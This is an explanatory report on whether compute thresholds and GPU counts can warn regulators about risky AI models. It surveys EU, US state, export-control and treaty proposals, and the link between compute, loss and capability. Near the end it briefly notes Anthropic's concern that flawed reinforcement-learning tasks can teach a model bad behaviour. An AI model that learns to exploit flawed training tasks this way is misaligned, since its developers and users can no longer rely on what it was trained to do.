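# Compute Thresholds as Proxies for AI Risk: Can GPU Counts Warn Regulators Before Deployment?

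## What does a compute threshold measure, and how many GPUs is it?

A compute threshold is a legally defined amount of computing power above which an AI developer or data center has more duties to a regulator, such as notifying it or carrying out a safety evaluation. Two figures recur in the rules. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and American orders and bills use 10^26. Both figures refer to the total calculations used to make a single model. Other rules and proposals use the number of chips or the speed of the data center that holds them.

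Regulators worry that a model might help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. Because that danger is hard to measure, they use computing power, which is easy to measure, as a proxy. They can test a model's dangers only once it exists, and by then its developer may already be using it, or a thief may have copied it. But the developer needs the chips before training can begin. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that developers can estimate the size of a training run before it begins and know it before release, because a run that ties up tens of thousands of chips needs a budget and a plan. Whether a regulator can do the same from outside, by watching who has the chips, depends first on how to convert a number of chips into an amount of computation.

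### Distance and speed

The chips are GPUs, or graphics processing units, which do many calculations in parallel. This report uses the term for any high-end chip that developers use to train or run AI models, whoever makes it. A cluster is a large number of GPUs networked to work on one job. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparison.

Developers use clusters for training and inference. During training, the cluster processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Most of the computation has traditionally gone into a long first phase called pre-training, which uses general data. Shorter phases follow, including fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well it scored. Inference is running the finished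 model to get answers or actions from it. Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally, by releasing it to customers, or internally, inside the company that made it.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations in its whole training run. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast a chip or cluster is. People often confuse the two abbreviations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares FLOP to the distance a car travels, FLOP/s to its speed, and the figure on a chip's data sheet to its top speed. Real jobs never hold the top speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a job achieves.

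A training threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, is set in terms of the total computation a developer has used or plans to use to train one model. A capacity threshold is based on the number of chips or the speed of a cluster, and so on how much computation the hardware could perform. Heim and Koessler distinguish the two because a capacity rule applies to possession of hardware alone, and the owner can use that hardware to deploy models as well as train them.

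A GPU count therefore measures only capacity. Ten thousand H100s might be training one very large model, answering customers' questions, or standing idle. They might also be doing work other than AI, since Nvidia markets the H100 for data analytics and matching DNA sequences too. To estimate training compute from the count, a regulator needs to know how long the chips ran, how well the job used them, and what share of them worked on the same model. The same amount of training compute can come from very different numbers of GPUs. One of the sample models in the European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. That could be 370 chips for six weeks or 3,700 chips for four days.

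### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method works from the design of the model:

C = 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are word fragments. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them P should include only the active parameters.

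The formula leaves out some detail, mainly the extra work of relating words to each other across long texts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, checks how much this matters for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%, which is small enough for most purposes.

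The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, U the utilization, and L the length of the run in seconds. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilization, that cluster would need 68 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as normal for leading models. The two methods have usually given results within a factor of two of each other, even when analysts have had to guess some of the inputs.

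The better approach depends on who is making the estimate. The research group Epoch AI keeps a large public database of AI models. Its methods document, *Estimation*, favors counting operations from a model's design, because the hardware approach usually means guessing at utilization. Erben and colleagues lean toward the hardware approach for regulators, who can demand the utilization figures that Epoch has to guess. Chips and running times also reveal less about a company's methods than parameters and data do, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the rough numbers. The Commission accepts either approach, as long as the developer's best judgment is that the estimate is within 30% of the true figure.

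### What the estimates leave out

If the design formula is applied only to pre-training, it misses the compute used afterward. Fine-tuning is easy to add by running the same formula on the new tokens. Reinforcement learning is harder to add because the model must generate many attempts before its parameters are updated, and D includes only the tokens the model trains on. The formula also misses the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another AI model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it, but generation can still use more compute overall because developers discard much of the output. If a model of the same size writes 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every token kept, more than three times as many as training on that token.

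The hardware formula includes all of this if it happens on the chips being counted. It misses work on other people's machines, such as generating synthetic data that a developer buys from a rival's model. It also cannot separate one activity from another on a shared cluster. If a run fails in its third week and the developer starts again, whether the total includes those three weeks depends on the start date chosen for the count.

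A legal threshold needs rules for what compute to count, and experts have not agreed on one set. The Commission's general principle is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples that are later discarded. The Commission excludes failed experiments, on the grounds that only the developers learned from them, not the model. It also excludes safety tests and the generation of publicly available synthetic data. In distillation, where one model is trained to imitate another, usually larger "parent" model, the Commission excludes the parent's compute. A developer could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent and report only a small fraction of that for the model distilled from it.

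Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, public or private, because an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text, or whether a person did. Heim and Koessler would go further and count only pre-training. They point out that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Measuring fine-tuning compute for every modified version of a model would create too much paperwork.

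That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training. With that split, a developer that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training would exactly meet the European threshold under the Commission's rules but fall 20% short under Heim and Koessler's. This difference is modest compared with the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26, but it could determine whether a company has to notify anyone.

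### From operations to chips

The hardware formula, turned around, gives the number of GPUs behind a threshold. Take an H100 with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, or about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Assume 40% utilization, the middle of the 30–50% range that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs. The chip then averages about 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so over that time one H100 does

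3.96 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Dividing the European threshold of 10^25 by this figure gives about 3,250 chips, and dividing 10^26 gives about 32,500. The two thresholds are equivalent to roughly seven million and seventy million H100-hours, respectively.

These are round numbers resting on assumptions, and changing the assumptions moves them a good deal.

| Assumption changed (90-day run; otherwise H100, 16-bit numbers, 40% utilization) | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP |
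|---|---|---|
| None | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| Utilization of 20% | 6,500 | 65,000 |
| Utilization of 60% | 2,170 | 21,700 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1,625 | 16,250 |
| A100, the previous generation | 10,300 | 103,000 |
| A chip 3.2 times as fast as the H100 | 1,030 | 10,300 |

Utilization is the clearest case. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, a threefold difference between a badly run cluster and a very well run one. A developer knows where it falls in that range, but an outsider with only a chip count doesn't, so any estimate the outsider makes about the model is uncertain by the same factor of three.

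The chip count also depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. A computer can use 32 bits, 16, 8 or fewer. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, and each halving of the length roughly doubles a chip's speed. According to Erben and colleagues, 16 bits was the industry standard in 2025, with 8-bit training showing promise. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. This is reasonable because, as Erben and colleagues report, models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at either precision. But a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training, and keeps its utilization up, reaches the same legal threshold with about half the chips.

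Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, double the figure above, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its own cluster explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips half the parameters because the developer has set them to zero. The figure above is the speed without sparsity. An official who used the larger number for an ordinary training run would conclude that 1,625 chips were enough for 10^25 FLOP when the developer needed 3,250.

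The GPU count also depends on the generation of hardware. Nvidia's H100 has a 16-bit peak about 3.2 times that of its predecessor, the A100, which peaks at 312 trillion operations per second. Another increase of that size would reduce the number of chips needed for 10^25 FLOP to about a thousand. A rule that set its line at 10,000 GPUs, with no further definition, would in effect have tripled its compute threshold without a vote when the industry moved from A100s to H100s.

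At the extremes, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days could take about 20,600 A100s at 20% utilization or about 1,080 H100s doing 8-bit work at 60%. The GPU count for the same legal threshold can therefore vary nineteenfold, even with the length of the run fixed.

### Units that survive a new chip

Regulators have dealt with the last of these problems, changing hardware, by counting performance in place of chips. The main official unit is total processing performance, or TPP, which the US government uses in export controls. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry in the control list whose technical notes define it. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. For the H100 at 16 bits:

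989 × 16 = 15,824.

Multiplying by the bit length cancels the advantage of short numbers. At 8 bits the H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, the same figure apart from rounding. TPP therefore describes a chip consistently across precisions, but the European training threshold doesn't adjust for precision. When a developer switches to 8-bit training, its cluster's TPP stays the same while its FLOP total grows twice as fast. Using TPP to predict when a model will cross a training threshold also requires knowing the training precision.

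TPP can be added up across chips, so it can be used to measure capacity. US export rules, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, require license applicants to state the total TPP of each item they want to ship. *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, in a version dated February 2025 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs the controls, allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient without an individual license. The limit is the total TPP of 1,700 H100s at 15,824 each.

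The same division gives the other common unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses any collection of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing speed. An A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16, or 4,992, so it counts as 0.32 of an H100. Ten thousand A100s make about 3,150 H100-equivalents, which is nearly enough for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days on the assumptions above. The University of Tübingen lists a plug-in card version of the H100 that is about three-quarters as fast as the standard one, so 1,000 chips sold as H100s might amount to only 765 H100-equivalents.

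Neither unit reflects memory, though memory is one of the main things that limit utilization, so BIS has had to account for it separately. When BIS eased its license reviews for some chips bound for China in January 2026, it set one ceiling on their TPP, at 21,000 (about 1.3 H100-equivalents), and another on how fast their memory can move data. Neither unit reflects networking either. Ten thousand H100-equivalents count the same whether they share one fast network or are scattered over fifty buildings, though training a single large model would be far easier on the networked chips.

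## Which laws and proposals use compute thresholds?

In December 2026, two laws with training thresholds are in force, the European Union's AI Act at 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 at 10^26. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The United States has also used capacity thresholds, which come closer to counting GPUs. A 2023 executive order told companies to report their largest clusters, but the next president revoked it less than fifteen months later. A rule in force since November 2026 sets a limit on computing capacity, but its purpose is to keep Chinese companies from renting chips they are barred from buying.

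### The European threshold

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. To identify such models early, the Act treats any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The second condition allows for an early warning, because the Commission's guidelines ask developers to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts. For a 90-day run, the notice could reach the Commission more than ten weeks before training ends. But the duty begins only once a model is planned, so a company that has bought chips and not yet decided what to train on them owes no notice.

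A developer whose model is above the threshold must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

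A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In deciding, it can consider the model's size, its training data, its scores on standard tests and how many people and businesses use it. A company that modifies someone else's model can also come under the Act. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for this at one-third of the compute used to train the original.

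The Commission can change the threshold, which is still 10^25, without a new law by adopting a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing the threshold.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the European rules with American state bills up to June 2026. It concludes that the European system covers more models, more kinds of risk and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws. Two reasons are the European system's lower threshold and its power to designate smaller models.

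### Three American states

California's legislature passed SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill's text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, whereas Heim and Koessler suggested counting only pre-training.

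A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much compute. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run, but the law doesn't require the company to tell the state that training has begun, how long it will last or which chips it uses.

Most of the duties come later and depend on the company's revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. "Deploy" here means making the model available to outsiders, unless the main purpose is testing. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer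 must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law places its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers' transparency reports must summarize their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

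Large developers' frameworks must also cover the decision to use a model extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, these developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries may be the only regular notice California gets about a model that its developer never releases.

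The revenue test adds a second proxy to the compute threshold. It spares small companies the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to who can afford a large training run. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet could train a model with well over 10^26 FLOP and face only the lighter duties. The legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the law's opening findings, which state that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need more legislation.

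California's procedure for revisiting its definitions is slower than Europe's. The California Department of Technology must review them every year and send recommendations to the legislature, which would have to amend the law. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, and the department stopped taking public comments for it in June 2026. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. At present, outsiders can check whether a company meets the definition only by estimating its training compute.

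New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue line. They differ mainly in what they require of developers above those lines. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and has already opened registration for the companies it will cover. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. According to CSIS, New York and California both considered mandatory outside evaluation but removed it before their bills became law. Similarly structured bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have not passed.

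All three laws mainly require companies to disclose how they manage risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey, defends that choice by arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Disclosure may be a sensible place to start, but it doesn't give the states much time to act, because they mostly learn about a model when the public does.

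SB 1047 would have gone further by putting duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers. The operator of a large cluster would have had to find out who its customers were and whether they planned to train a model big enough for the bill to cover. No state has since put that idea into law.

The federal government has no equivalent threshold. The Trump administration has asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws, including any it considers burdensome, and CSIS reports that the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill. So far, the federal government has reacted to capabilities more than to compute. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered requiring a review of such models before release, but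 the order it issued in June made the review voluntary. A finding about a finished model prompted the order, and compute thresholds are supposed to anticipate that kind of evidence.

### The cluster threshold the United States dropped

The 10^26 figure in the state laws comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Companies had to report their training plans, their measures to protect the finished model from theft, and their safety test results.

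The order also had a capacity threshold, the closest any American rule has come to using a GPU count as an early warning. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. The requirement applied to clusters that were in a single data center, had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and were suitable for training AI, regardless of what the owner intended to do with them.

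At the H100's 16-bit speed, that line works out at

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips.

The order didn't specify a precision, and at 8 bits about 50,500 would be enough.

The two thresholds in the order didn't match each other very well. A cluster of 101,000 H100s, enough to be reportable, would need only 29 days at 40% utilization to reach 10^26 operations. Given 90 days, a developer could do the same with about 32,500 chips, less than a third as many. The capacity threshold would have caught only the very largest sites, and the government would have had to rely on developers to report runs on anything smaller.

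In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation requiring these reports every quarter from any company that was carrying out a covered training run, acquiring a covered cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. It raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and specified that peak computing speed be measured without sparsity, which gives the lower figure. The government would have had up to six months' notice of both chip acquisitions and training runs.

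President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never finalized the regulation. So there is no long record of quarterly reports to help judge whether the cluster threshold would have worked.

### The export-control thresholds

The Biden administration had also put compute thresholds into export controls. A week before it left office, it published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS meant to limit how much computing capacity most countries could import in advanced chips, with a quota per country of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 H100s, through 2027. The rule also controlled the export of unpublished model weights, the parameters of a trained model, for certain advanced models. The training threshold for these models was again 10^26 operations.

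BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew it in November 2026 through a new regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which contains the only capacity threshold for AI chips that is now in force among the rules described here. (The regulation speaks of "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with that one.)

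The new rule deals with a gap in the older controls, which required a license to ship advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China but not to rent them the same chips over the internet. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009 that cloud computing did not count as an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use a data center in, say, Malaysia to run chips that exporters could not have shipped to it in China without a license.

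Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if it knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, and to foreign subsidiaries of all of them. "Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by the H100's TPP gives

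12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

A cluster of 758 H100s at 40% utilization would do about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. It would need 386 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. So a customer that stays just under the export limit could still train a useful model, but would struggle to reach either of the main training thresholds unless it had chips elsewhere. The limit covers running models as well as training them.

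The 12 million TPP can be in one data center or spread over several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to work as one. This definition takes some account of networking, but a company might avoid the rule by leaving its sites unconnected. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether the rule would count them together, and whether to keep the computing power for Chinese customers separate. Splitting 1,500 GPUs between unconnected sites would hamper a large training run but matter far less to a customer that wanted to run many copies of an existing model.

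The license requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center that bought its chips for other customers later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a license. Centers that were already doing so when the rule took effect on November 19, 2026 have until February 17, 2027 to get one. BIS will decide applications case by case. It has exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, because it does not consider them as great a threat to national security.

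A separate part of the rule, which has no such threshold, requires a license for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Over time, they could give BIS a partial record of where American companies are installing GPUs in those five countries.

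That record would be a by-product of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to prevent companies from using foreign data centers to get around existing restrictions. It applies based on where the customer has its headquarters, not on how dangerous its model might be. An American company can rent a hundred times as much computing power from the same data center without needing a license under the 12 million TPP limit. The interim rule is already binding, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change the limit.

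### Proposals to ban large training runs

Some proposals would use thresholds to stop development rather than monitor it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law.

The most detailed plan built on compute is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with three thresholds:

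- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.

The ban would begin at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. A developer could reach that level in 90 days with about 325 H100s. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the capacity threshold would apply to many university laboratories and smaller companies as well as the leading developers.

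The authors give several reasons for such low numbers. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and they think that a threshold set too high could be catastrophic, while one set too low would mean giving up some useful technology. Good models also already exist not far above the treaty's limit. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both below the level at which European law would presume systemic risk. Finally, developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP when the treaty took effect would be more capable than one trained with 10^24 today.

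That last reason is a problem for the treaty too, because a fixed limit on compute would slowly become less strict. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as training itself, and let the parties change the thresholds later. Restricting research is much more intrusive than counting chips, and they propose it because they think limits on compute alone would not hold back capabilities for long.

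The treaty's capacity threshold exists to make its training thresholds enforceable. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so a small group outside the monitored sites could easily break the rule on approval. But the same chips would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. To finish a banned run in a reasonable time, a developer would have to gather hundreds of chips in one place, which would itself be a violation that inspectors could look for without knowing what the chips were doing. Inside the monitored sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training new models from using existing ones, which the treaty would still allow.

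The authors acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, that it would mean giving up some benefits of AI, and that inspections could expose sensitive information. Whether these drawbacks are justified depends largely on how likely one thinks extinction is, and the authors argue that even a 10% chance would be enough. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower has little reason to accept a limit of 16 chips, but may still find the design useful as an example of how a rule about hardware can support a rule about training.

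### Chips, training and release

The table compares the rules and the treaty draft. The H100 figures assume 16-bit numbers without sparsity.

| Rule | What it counts | Who reports or applies | What follows | At what stage | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP for one model | Developer, to the European Commission | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that the model will | In force |
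| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations for one model; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Developer, to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Mainly release; internal use for large developers | In force; first review due by January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Developer, to the public and the state | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Mainly release and after | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
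| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Developer, to the public and the state | Similar duties, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Mainly release and after | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26 operations for one model; clusters over 10^20 operations per second (about 101,000 H100s) | Developers and cluster owners, to Commerce | Reports on plans, tests and hardware | Planning a run; acquiring a cluster | Ended January 2025 |
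| Commerce reporting proposal (2024) | As in the executive order | Developers and cluster owners, to Commerce | Quarterly reports | Up to six months ahead | No final rule |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 790 million TPP per country (about 50,000 H100s); 10^26 operations for some model weights | Exporters, to BIS | Quotas and licenses | Export | Withdrawn November 2026 without enforcement |
| Remote access rule (2026) | Over 12 million TPP for Chinese and certain other customers (about 758 H100s) | Chip suppliers and data centers, to BIS | License | Before shipment or a change of use | In force; comments open until January 19, 2027 |
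| Treaty draft (2025) | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP for one run; 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Developers and chip owners, to the coalition | Monitoring or a ban | Before training; on gathering chips | Proposal only |

Of the laws in force, only the European one requires developers to notify a regulator because of an unfinished training run. California's definition applies from the start of training, but its reporting duties mostly begin at release, or at internal use if the company is large enough. New York's and Illinois's laws will be similar. The remote access rule applies earliest, before the chips leave the supplier, but it selects customers by nationality and does not cover an American or European developer's own cluster.

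The 2023 order would have closed that gap by requiring owners of very large clusters to report them, regardless of who the owners were or what models they later trained. Nothing has replaced the order, so an American company can now install 100,000 H100s in the United States without having to report the purchase under any of these rules.

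## How well does compute predict dangerous capabilities?

A regulator who knew the location of every large cluster would still need a reason to believe that the largest training runs produce the most dangerous models. The usual argument is that more training compute makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction brings a wider range of abilities, and some of those abilities can help people do harm. Compute is a good guide to how well a model predicts text, but only a rough guide to what it can do and a poor guide to how much harm follows.

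The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time, because developers keep learning to get more from the same compute. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute to train than the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American state laws.

### Compute and prediction error

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers measure its errors on text that was not in the training data. At each position, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these values is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and it would be zero for a perfect predictor.

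Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate loss to compute. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement than the last. A developer can train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it. The link between compute and loss is the best-supported part of the argument for compute thresholds, but it holds for a given design and training method, as Heim and Koessler note, and a better method shifts the whole curve.

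Until recently, outsiders had little data on the loss of leading models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures and proposed that developers use loss to compare models and agree on safety limits. OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news (*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. A seemingly small change in loss can evidently accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

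The decline has not been steady. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The chart plots loss against release date, so it can't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the acceleration might be an artifact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test data are a small sample drawn from its own code.

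### Prediction error and capability

Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But two models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later.

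Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o and gained ten points over it from a clear drop in loss. OpenAI's o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, mostly through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

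Epoch AI sees a similar pattern across the industry. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on Epoch's public capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

These figures weaken the case for loss as a predictor more than the case for compute. The European Commission's rules count compute used for reinforcement learning toward a model's total, so doing more of it moves a developer closer to the threshold. But the total still understates the gain in capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. Yet a developer that uses 20% of its compute after pre-training, as DeepSeek reportedly did for R1, has a FLOP total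 only a quarter higher than it would be from pre-training alone.

Compute has one advantage over loss as a basis for regulation. Kaplan warns that a developer could easily adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Cutting compute does make the model weaker if the training methods stay the same. Kaplan also warns that if a rule based on either measure restricts only pre-training, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic considers riskier because flawed training tasks can teach a model bad behavior. This is an argument against Heim and Koessler's suggestion that regulators count only pre-training compute.

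A regulator could not use even a reliable forecast of average ability to predict when a particular dangerous skill will appear. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss. A regulator who knew that next year's model would have a loss of 0.70 could expect it to be better at most things, but could not tell from that number whether it would help an amateur make a virus.

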